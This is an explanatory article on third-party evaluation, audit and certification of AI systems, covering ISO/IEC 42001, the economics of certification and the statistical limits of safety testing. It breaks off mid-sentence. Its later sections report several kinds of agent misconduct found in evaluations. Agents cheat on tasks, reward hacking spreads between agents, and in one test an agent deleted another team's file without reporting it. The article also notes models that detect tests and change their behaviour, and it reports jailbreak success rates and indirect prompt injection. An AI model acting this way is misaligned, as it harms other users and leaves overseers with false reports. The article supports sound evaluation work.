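# Safety evaluation and third-party certification of AI systems: how they are promoted and the case for them

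## Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence is the testing or auditing of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by a body independent of both the developer and the buyer. Such checks are routine for electrical goods, food and company accounts, but they are newer and less extensive for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems receive less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, corporate financial statements or food supply chains do.

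Governments, standards bodies and companies are now developing such checks, and they have taken most of their vocabulary from older industries, where the words have fairly narrow meanings. People use the same words more loosely in press releases and political debate. A company that calls its AI "certified" may have had its paperwork audited, its product tested or its staff examined, and readers need to find out which to judge the claim.

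### The terms

An evaluation measures a property of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it. A typical one measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous help when asked. The result is a figure or a finding, and somebody else has to decide whether it is good enough. Verification checks a claim against evidence. If a developer states that only twenty employees can copy its model, the verifier looks at the access records. An audit is a broader, systematic check of an organisation's claims, or of its compliance with a standard, based on evidence. Auditors read documents, interview staff and watch processes, and they may also use evaluations.

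Certification adds a decision by a third party, which formally states that a product, process, organisation or person meets a specified standard. Even a thorough test cannot lead to certification if there is no standard to meet. Accreditation formally recognises that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to assess or certify others. For example, a firm that certifies software companies would seek accreditation.

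Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that something meets requirements. In the lecture *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (2026), Tetsuya Gunji, a lead assessor at Japan's accreditation body for information management systems, classifies it by who does the assessing. In first-party assessment, a company declares its own conformity. In second-party assessment, a customer audits its supplier. In third-party assessment, an independent body does the checking. A developer's own testers are therefore first-party assessors, however good they are. A bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it is a second party, with strong reason to look for faults that would cost it money and less reason to look for harm to anyone else.

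Gunji uses "certification" to mean any third-party audit, which makes "third-party certification" redundant. Usage in AI is looser. An outside body can test a model or audit a company without certifying anything, so it helps to reserve "certification" for cases that end in a certificate.

### The organisations involved

Standards bodies write the requirements. The main international ones for AI are ISO and IEC, which have run a joint committee on AI since 2017, and the engineers' association IEEE. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain or ISMS-AC in Japan, check the certifiers. Commercial certifiers sell audits and issue certificates, often in many countries. BSI (2026), for example, announced in March that it held accreditation for AI management systems from American, British and Dutch bodies. Non-profit evaluators, of which the American group METR is one of the best known, test the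 models of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI) and work on testing methods. Public institutes do similar work for governments. Japan's AISI also has a working group on how conformity assessment might apply to AI.

### From standard to certificate

The most developed certification chain in AI belongs to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process, not for how its product performs. Organisations that develop, provide or use AI can apply it. They define a scope and a policy, assess the risks, assign responsibilities, operate their controls, check the results and improve. According to ISMS-AC (2026), an annex adds 38 controls for dealing with AI risks, grouped under ten objectives. The applicant lists its chosen controls in a "statement of applicability",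 which auditors use to guide the audit.

ISMS-AC's seminar slides (2026) list the standard for each level of Japan's scheme: ISO/IEC 17011 for the accreditation body, ISO/IEC 42006 for the certifiers and ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisations seeking certification. ISO and IEC published 42006 on 7 July 2025. The next day, ISMS-AC began accepting applications from certifiers under its own accreditation criteria, *ＡＩＭＳ認証機関認定基準及び指針* (2025), which adopt the international text unchanged. It accredited its first two certifiers, SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan, on 14 January 2026, according to JIPDEC's *ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初の AIMS認定* (2026). The scheme is still small compared with the one for information security, in which 27 accredited certifiers in Japan had certified 8,435 organisations by March 2026, by Gunji's count.

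ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, set out what a certifier must do to be accredited. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Every auditor needs at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year's work connected with AI, and 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. Auditors must also have completed either ten audit days or three full management system audits.

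One year is a low requirement for someone who may have to judge how a company builds language models. The standard compensates by applying many of its requirements to the audit team as a whole, which must understand machine learning, software development, risk assessment and the applicant's line of business. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible. People with this mix of skills are evidently scarce, since the standard lets a team leader count experience of information security audits in place of AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication.

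Other clauses protect impartiality. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, and the text expressly forbids doing so under the name "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses if they contain only generic, publicly available information. The auditors may not make the certification decision. The certifier also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the turnover of the companies it audits.

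A separate and sensible rule covers material the applicant wants to keep secret. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the applicant will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit does not go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

In the lecture *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介*, Kyōhei Fushida (2026), the manager in charge at the Japanese technology company NTT DATA, describes the certification process from the applicant's side. The company compared its existing rules with the standard, wrote an operating manual to close the gaps, then put the manual into practice and checked it through internal audits. A first outside audit focused on whether the documents matched the standard. After the company dealt with the recommendations, a second audit examined whether practice matched the documents.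 Fushida found the standard hard to interpret because it describes a state to reach but not how to reach it, so NTT DATA had to decide for itself how much was enough.

The two audits follow the general rules. Stage 1 covers the design of the management system and the applicant's readiness. Stage 2 covers whether the system works and the applicant follows its own policies. If the auditors find a major failure to meet a requirement, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. For a minor failure, the certifier needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. Auditors work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer stating this.

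TÜV Rheinland (2025) gives the scope of the resulting certificate as the "development and provision" of one generative AI product, LITRON Generative Assistant. Fushida explains that NTT DATA chose not to certify the whole company and instead picked a product whose risks and value were both clear. The same certifier's second certificate is narrower. TÜV Rheinland (2026) reported that it went to the IT services firm Uniadex and covers an internal chat application. Neither certificate supports conclusions about the rest of its holder's AI.

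The certificate runs for three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before renewal, the first within twelve months of its decision to certify, and a full recertification audit in the third year. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they must cover changes since the last visit, complaints, the repair of earlier faults and how the company advertises its certificate. A company that persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or refuses the audits, faces suspension of its certificate.

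Fushida's slides for the same lecture (2026) date NTT DATA's certificate to 7 November 2025, more than two months before ISMS-AC accredited TÜV Rheinland Japan. NTT DATA later received a version that bears the ISMS-AC accreditation. So a certificate can exist without accreditation, and a reader has to look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

### What a certificate can cover

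Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by academics, auditors and companies, defines certification more broadly, as covering an organisation or its personnel, systems or products. In the Japanese scheme, separate bodies already certify and register individual auditors, according to ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*.

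IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies products. Its assessors examine an AI system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and the certificate attaches to the system itself. Because these criteria are ethical, a pass is little evidence of whether the system would, for instance, help somebody break into a computer network. Bodies that certify products work under ISO/IEC 17065, a different general standard from the one for bodies that certify management systems. *JIS Q 42006* (2026), the Japanese Standards Association's national edition of 42006, explains in its introduction that a product scheme may take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid testing the same thing twice. The product scheme still has to reach its own decision.

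The object can also be a single claim. A developer might state that it deletes customers' conversations after thirty days, and an outside body could confirm only that claim. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose include such checks. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would separately evaluate its systems and practices against standards.

### Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show that a model is safe?

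The certificate establishes that, within the stated scope and in the samples the auditors examined, the organisation ran a system for managing AI risks that met the standard. It does not mean that the certifier has approved any of the organisation's products, and the rules for certifiers prohibit the holder from referring to the certificate in a way that implies this. The holder also may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, and the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

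An organisation can follow a sound process and still produce an unsafe model, because it largely sets its own objectives. Stage 2 confirms that the company follows its own policies. The Certification Working Group saw this weakness in the AI management and governance standards of the time, which focused on how organisations make and implement decisions and gave no clear direction on whether the aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. A developer could in principle identify a risk, record it, accept it at a level that outsiders would find alarming, and still conform.

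The certificate has some value, because a company with no risk assessment, or with nobody in charge of AI risks, should fail the audit. ISMS-AC's *Accreditation of AIMS Certification Bodies* says only that organisations that operate such a system "can be expected to achieve safer and more trustworthy development". This is a prediction based on what good management tends to achieve, and the audit does not have to include any measurement of how the model behaves.

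### Is a developer's report of an outside test a certification?

If a frontier developer lets an outside group test a new model before release and describes the findings in the documentation published with the model, the test is a third-party evaluation, provided the group is independent. It may reveal far more about the model than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would, because the testers worked on the model itself. But it is not a certification, because the testers normally have no agreed standard with a pass mark and make no formal decision that the model has met one.

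It also matters who writes the summary. When the developer writes it, readers have a first party's account of a third party's work. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An outsider can seldom tell from public information alone whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. A report that the testers publish themselves, with control over the wording, is better evidence, though it is still an evaluation, not a certification.

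Most of what is needed to turn such tests into certification is missing. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, illustrate the sequence with fairness: a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines fairness, a set procedure specifies how to assess it, tools measure it, and only then can anyone certify that a system has passed. For the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, the tools have developed faster than agreed pass marks. The assessors also lack a counterpart to the accreditation chain. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers and a public-interest body to oversee them.

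## The argument that certification makes AI safer

The usual case for certification comes from economics. Customers often cannot tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one, so a developer that spends money on safety gets little back for it. A reliable certificate would let customers see the difference and pay for it. Set out step by step, the argument has five premises, the last of which should follow from the others:

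1. Outsiders cannot tell safer AI systems from less safe ones.
2. Assessors can.
3. Developers of unsafe systems cannot cheaply obtain the same certificate.
4. Buyers, insurers or regulators act on the certificate.
5. Developers therefore invest in safety.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) argues that certification narrows the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, and that companies raise their standards because they gain credit for meeting the criteria and risk exposure if they do not. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the Digital Trust Council published in July, adds a commercial argument that firms which invest seriously in safety cannot prove it to customers or investors, so the market cannot reward them. The paper calls the result a "market for lemons", a phrase from a well-known paper about used cars.

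### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), the economist Akerlof (1970) started from the fact that sellers know more about their cars than buyers do. Since buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

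This can destroy a market. In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold at any price, even though every sale could leave both buyer and seller better off. The quality of cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer therefore has a quality of p/2, which a buyer values at only three-quarters of p. Above a price of 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

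Akerlof also noticed that the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, rather than to the seller who provided it, because it raises the average quality that buyers expect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see the same problem in AI. One company may pay for safety staff and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, while a rival pays for neither and uses identical marketing language.

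### A worked example

Suppose buyers value a safe AI system at 100 and an unsafe one at 40, and competition among them pushes prices up to those values. A safe system costs 80 to produce and an unsafe one 30. Half of all systems are safe.

If buyers cannot tell which half of the systems are safe, they will pay the average value, 70. Producers of safe systems would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40. Safe systems disappear even though buyers would have paid more for them than they cost to produce. Their producers would have stayed if at least two-thirds of systems had been safe, since the average value would then have reached 80, enough to cover the cost of production.

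A reliable certificate with a fee of 10 brings the safe producers back, because they can charge 100 and keep 10 after paying for production and the certificate.

| Situation | Safe producer's profit | Unsafe producer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can tell systems apart | 20 | 10 |
| Buyers pay the average, 70 | −10 | 40 |
| Safe producers have left | 0 | 10 |
| Reliable certificate, fee of 10 | 10 | 10 |

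Real assessors make mistakes, so an unsafe producer might apply anyway. Passing would raise its price from 40 to 100, a gain of 60. If its chance of passing is q, applying brings in 60q on average and costs 10, so it stays away only if q is below one in six. If q is above one in five, every unsafe producer applies, and enough of them pass to pull the price of certified systems below 90, so safe producers leave again.

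A fee due only on a pass deters nobody, because an unsafe producer would gain 50 if it passed and lose nothing if it failed. Wrongly failing safe systems also does damage. A safe producer that has already spent 80 can sell an uncertified system for only 40, so it needs at least a five in six chance of passing to break even.

A fee of 10 is also slightly too high for premise 5. At that fee both types of producer earn 10, so a developer that could build either system has no reason to choose the safe one. Safety adds 50 to its costs and 60 to its price, which leaves 10 to cover the certificate. A fee of 5 would make safety the better investment, but a producer with an unsafe system would then apply for certification if its chance of passing were above one in twelve. To deter such producers, the scheme needs a stricter test or a heavier penalty for failing.

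Certification can also be wasteful. If seven in ten systems were safe, the average price would be 82, and safe producers would stay in the market without a certificate, earning 2 each. If a certificate were available for 10, each of them would buy it and earn 10 instead. The same systems would reach the same buyers, but safe producers would now pay fees. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that costly or imperfect certification can even make the uncertified market collapse and leave people much worse off overall. The case for certifying such a market is that, without certificates, unsafe producers earn 52 and safe ones only 2, so developers free to choose which to build would soon stop building safe systems.

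### What outsiders can see

Cihon and colleagues distinguish "credence attributes", which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, from "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect without inside information. Bias is a credence attribute, because a single answer rarely reveals it but thousands may. Whether a company tested its model thoroughly before release is a Potemkin attribute.

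Companies do not volunteer much of the missing information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from tougher indicators, but companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The index measures openness, and a secretive company could still build a safe system, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

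Ordinary users also struggle to tell good AI systems from bad ones when they can try them. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 330 paid participants judged images of skin for signs of cancer, decided loan applications and looked for fake hotel reviews. For each decision they could rely on themselves or on one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Participants who saw only the systems' names picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance. They learned very little over 30 rounds, although they found out after each one whether the answer was right.

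The experiment makes learning harder than usual because the researchers replaced the pool of systems after every round. A real company can keep using a chatbot that has worked well for it. Outside researchers can also test any public model, and much third-party assessment works this way. Premise 1 is therefore too sweeping for everyday errors. The premise is much stronger for an AI company's internal practices and for rare disasters, where experience comes too late to help.

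The lemons argument depends on sellers knowing more about quality than buyers do, as the seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon. In Akerlof's model, trade goes ahead normally when both sides have the same estimate of quality. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier developers have a limited ability to understand the risks of their own systems. If developers and buyers are equally ignorant of a danger, the lemons argument does not apply to it.

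Outside assessment can still help in that case by finding the fault. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that revealed safety problems, which developers fixed before release. This benefit does not depend on a certificate or a buyer who reads one, but assessors must still be able to measure what matters (premise 2). Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that frontier systems increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour.

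### The price of cheating

The worked example shows why Cihon and colleagues want failure to damage a producer's reputation or business. If the law bars a failed system from sale, an unsafe producer that applies and fails loses its ordinary profit of 10 as well as the fee, so it applies only if its chance of passing is above two in seven. With a heavier penalty, the scheme can therefore use a less accurate test without charging safe producers more. The penalty must be limited, however, because good developers also fear failing unfairly. Cihon and colleagues warn that an onerous assessment may put off applicants who would have passed.

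Failing a test damages a seller's reputation only if people hear about it. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) analyses sellers who can pay for a test and then hide the score. A buyer who sees no score cannot tell whether the seller skipped the test or failed it, and so allows for both possibilities. This protects sellers who failed and penalises those who had an innocent reason for not applying. Stahl and Strausz (2017) also observe that when sellers choose whether to seek certification, buyers take a missing certificate as a sign of low quality. Publishing the names of all applicants would stop sellers from hiding failures this way, though it might also reduce the number of applicants.

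Existing management system certification is more lenient than the model, since an applicant can fix even a major fault and still pass. This is sensible if the fix is real, but a company that only wanted the certificate may lose no more than some time and another audit fee.

The greater danger is an assessor that hardly checks at all, and assessors whom applicants choose and pay have an obvious reason to be lenient. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes accusations against Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold help with data security and privacy certification. An anonymous article alleged that Delve had produced identical audit reports, invented evidence of security controls and sent the certification work to unaccredited firms abroad. Delve disputes this and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers said they were moving to rivals. If the allegations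 are true, passing had little to do with an applicant's security, so the certificate could not screen anyone out.

### Whether anyone acts on a certificate

Other participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues saw an accuracy label for each AI system. The label was truthful but incomplete, because a third of the lemons also had high accuracy scores despite poor training data. People with labels used AI about as often as people without, but they chose better systems. They earned about 36 more coins per task when three in ten systems were lemons, equivalent to a little over one extra correct answer in ten, and about 24 more when six in ten were. When nine in ten were lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

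Another group saw everything, including the quality of the training data, so they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. People do use a simple signal, but even perfect information changes their behaviour less than it should.

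Some buyers will also pay for protection. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose to use the AI tended to overpay. The conditions were favourable because the guarantee was absolute and the cost of a leak was easy to calculate, neither of which is true of an AI safety certificate.

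Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firms had expertise on the subject, and 14% (eight people) rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Oliver Nixon, who led the research, adds in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general, so the weakness seems particular to AI.

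Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, names the organisers as Reframe Venture, Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC. They promote responsible AI as an investment, and Reframe Venture offers training in it. These interests are a reason to trust the enthusiastic answers somewhat less. The admissions of ignorance are more believable, since respondents had little reason to invent them, and they suggest that investors could use a trustworthy certificate. None of these figures measures whether an investor has ever turned down a company over safety.

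### Buyers who want speed

Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. If so, even an accurate certificate might have no commercial value. Delay weakens the commercial case further. In the worked example, safety is the better investment only if the fee and the cost of any delay total less than 10. A frontier developer that waits a month for an assessor may lose far more to its competitors than it pays in fees.

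They reply that large organisations should use certificates in decisions they already make, such as what to buy, how to price insurance and where to invest. A hospital's staff may never look for a certificate, but its purchasing department can refuse to buy an AI system without one. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect audits to help developers win contracts from governments and regulated industries.

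This plan is reasonable, but it assumes that premise 4 is not yet true of the market as a whole, since someone still has to persuade or compel purchasing departments. However, not every buyer has to care about certification. A developer with enough cautious customers can recover the certification fee from them, even if other buyers keep choosing the cheapest product.

### False confidence and minimum standards

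A certificate could make things worse if people stop checking for themselves. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. An assessor may certify a system that does not meet the criteria, or the system may meet criteria that do little for the goal they are meant to serve. For example, a rule that requires a particular dataset because it represents different groups well could hold a system back once better datasets appear.

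Even an accurate assessor's certificate means less when more of the systems on the market are bad. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, good systems always received the high accuracy label, and so did a third of bad ones. When three in ten systems were bad, seven of every eight with the label were good. When nine in ten were bad, only one in four was. Participants in that worst market relied on AI far too much, but no more than people who had no labels, so the label does not seem to have made them careless, though it did not prevent their overreliance either.

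Certifiers can reduce the danger by stating exactly what they examined and when the finding expires. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for instance after a major change to the model. Without a certificate, most customers would fall back on the developer's own claims, which are no safer to rely on.

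The minimum standard may also become the most that anyone does. In the worked example, a certified system sells for 100, so a producer that spends another 5 on safety earns 5 less. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call this the "floor-as-ceiling paradox". They propose several tiers of certificate, with the higher ones requiring evidence that a system benefits people as well as avoiding harm. Tiers would give developers a reason to go beyond the minimum. Requiring evidence of benefit is less convincing as a safety measure, because a system can be both very useful and very dangerous, so a higher tier for safety would need stricter safety requirements.

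Raising the single pass mark has side effects. The American Economic Association summarises a study by Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis in which stricter certification attracted more new sellers of both very high and very low quality. Decent sellers who miss the higher mark raise the average quality of the uncertified group, which makes the poor sellers in it harder to spot.

### Harm to strangers

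The most serious objection is that customers will pay to avoid leaked data or wrong answers, but have much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Suppose that every system in the worked example, certified or not, has a one in 10,000 chance of doing 5 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is 500 per system, many times the profit on it. A developer that could remove that risk for 15 should clearly do so, but buyers would pay nothing extra, and a safe producer's profit of 10 would become a loss of 5.

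A certifier could also require a measure that protects strangers, so that buyers who want the certificate for their own protection pay for both. In the example, this would work if the extra measure cost less than 10. But a competing certifier could leave the measure out and offer buyers the same personal protection for less. Developers share some interest in preventing disasters because, as Brundage and colleagues note, one notorious accident can set back a whole industry, but each developer would prefer its rivals to bear the cost.

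*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) favours insurance, audits and purchasing rules as ways to govern AI, but does not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. Its formula for the value of an AI investment counts private returns, and includes harm to others only if somebody deliberately adds it. Liability law can bring some of that harm into the calculation by making developers pay for the damage they cause, and insurers would then want evidence of safety. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage.

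For catastrophic risks, the argument therefore depends mostly on regulators. They can require the standard to protect people who neither make nor use the system, and they can bar developers from selling a system, or even using it internally, without a certificate. A voluntary scheme doesn't cover developers that decline to join, and their systems can still endanger the public however careful other developers are.

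## What safety tests can establish

The second premise of the economic argument is that assessors can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, since certificates cannot reward safe developers otherwise. Assessors can often do this for frequent, everyday failures. Rare disasters are much harder to rule out, and so is bad behaviour that a model shows only when nobody is testing it.

Much confusion comes from using a narrow test result to support a broad claim. For any claim about an AI system, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, suggests asking what exactly the claim is, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims that a model can reason. Similarly, a test in which a model refused 300 harmful requests does not establish that the model is safe, because that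 claim covers every request anyone will ever send.

### Kinds of evidence

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do without safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public might get much less from them. Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has the capability, as long as it did not cheat, but failure is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because someone with better prompts or tools might still succeed.

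Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do in ordinary work, such as how often it flatters users or cheats on a task. Their results show how often a behaviour occurs on a stated set of tasks, and can be used to compare models. They do little to predict what happens when someone tries to misuse the model.

Adversarial testing covers deliberate misuse: testers attack a model's safeguards with the tricks a criminal might use and count how often they succeed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, holds public competitions for this. According to its public record of test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models in a contest in November 2026, and 2.8% worked. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so an assessor learns little when a small team finds nothing. At an earlier contest with AISI, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000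 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The two contests tested different models, so comparing these rates doesn't show whether safeguards have improved.

A low failure rate per attempt can look more reassuring than it should. Gray Swan measured a 2.9% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse fail in a single attempt. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 77% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers may close attackers' accounts. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Adversarial testing can prove that a safeguard breaks and indicate how much effort that takes with known methods, but it cannot prove that a safeguard is unbreakable.

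Assessors can also check the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, describes three ways to do this. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests, which may expose scoring errors or results that change when the wording changes slightly. They can examine how the developer designed the tests, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they can follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release the model and look for gaps, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. A design review misses mistakes in how the developer ran the tests. Documents describe the safeguards the developer intended, which may differ from the ones in operation.

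### An early trial of process review

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a broader kind of review on two real systems. Their method has the assessor interview everyone from senior managers to end users, collect data, code and documents, and grade each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading". It also includes a useful overall rating for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge.

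One system tagged business documents at a large private firm. The interviews revealed that managers had pushed for it to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected the people who needed housing, but had no way to find out. A test of the model alone would probably have missed both faults.

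But the trials were small. Kim and colleagues interviewed eleven people about the two systems and asked six experts what they thought of the method. They did not collect either system's data, performance figures or documentation, so they tested the interviews but not the half of the method that judges results. The firm had already retired the document tool. One expert thought the method suited general-purpose AI less well, and another could not imagine any former employer volunteering for it. Outsiders can evidently find management faults by asking questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that to learn whether finding these faults makes systems safer, researchers would have to follow organisations for years and compare them with others that had no such review.

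### How many trials are enough?

If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher failure rate, the system would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time, so a test with no failures puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n.

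300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that fails once in every 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing all 300. To show that the rate is below one in a million, assessors need three million trials without a failure.

A failure rate of one in a million requests may still be too high for a popular product. If each of 1.2 billion weekly users sends one request a week, that rate produces about 1,200 failures a week. Most people would accept that many rude answers, but nobody should accept that many answers that give somebody real help with a biological weapon.

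Counting trials without a failure works well for minor faults and badly for catastrophic ones. Frontier developers partly avoid this problem, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, by first testing whether a model has a dangerous capability and requiring safeguards only if it does. If a model cannot help with a weapon even with its safeguards off, it does not need safeguards that hold a million times in a row. The safety claim then depends on the capability test, and as models improve, fewer of them will be found to lack dangerous capabilities.

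### Do the trials resemble real use?

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the system will receive. Asking one question 300 times shows how reliably the system answers that question, and even 300 different questions show little about how it behaves in Bengali if they are all in English. The bound is especially unreliable for attacks, because attackers search for requests that make the system fail, and a random sample of ordinary use would not represent those requests.

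Testing AI agents one at a time may also mislead if customers will use them in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An assessor could run thousands of trials on single agents without a failure, calculate a very low bound on the failure rate, and still badly underestimate how often a team would fail. Failures within a team would also not be independent, since one makes the next more likely.

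### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

The best recent evidence for the second premise is a comparison Gray Swan published in December 2026. Its researchers gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. In one scenario, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

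| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. It is useful information for a buyer who wants an agent that does not cut corners, and the buyer could hardly have learned it from the developers' advertising. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers cannot simply train their models on them.

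Models close together in the table are harder to tell apart. According to Faisal, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end almost reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which shows how consistently a model behaves in that scenario, but 25 scenarios are still a small sample of the work people give to agents.

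The table also does not rank models by safety in general. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A certificate based on either test would have to specify the property it covered. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers, which raises a question about its independence.

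### The trial with biology novices

Written tests can exaggerate danger. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but a high score does not show that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other group could use only the internet.

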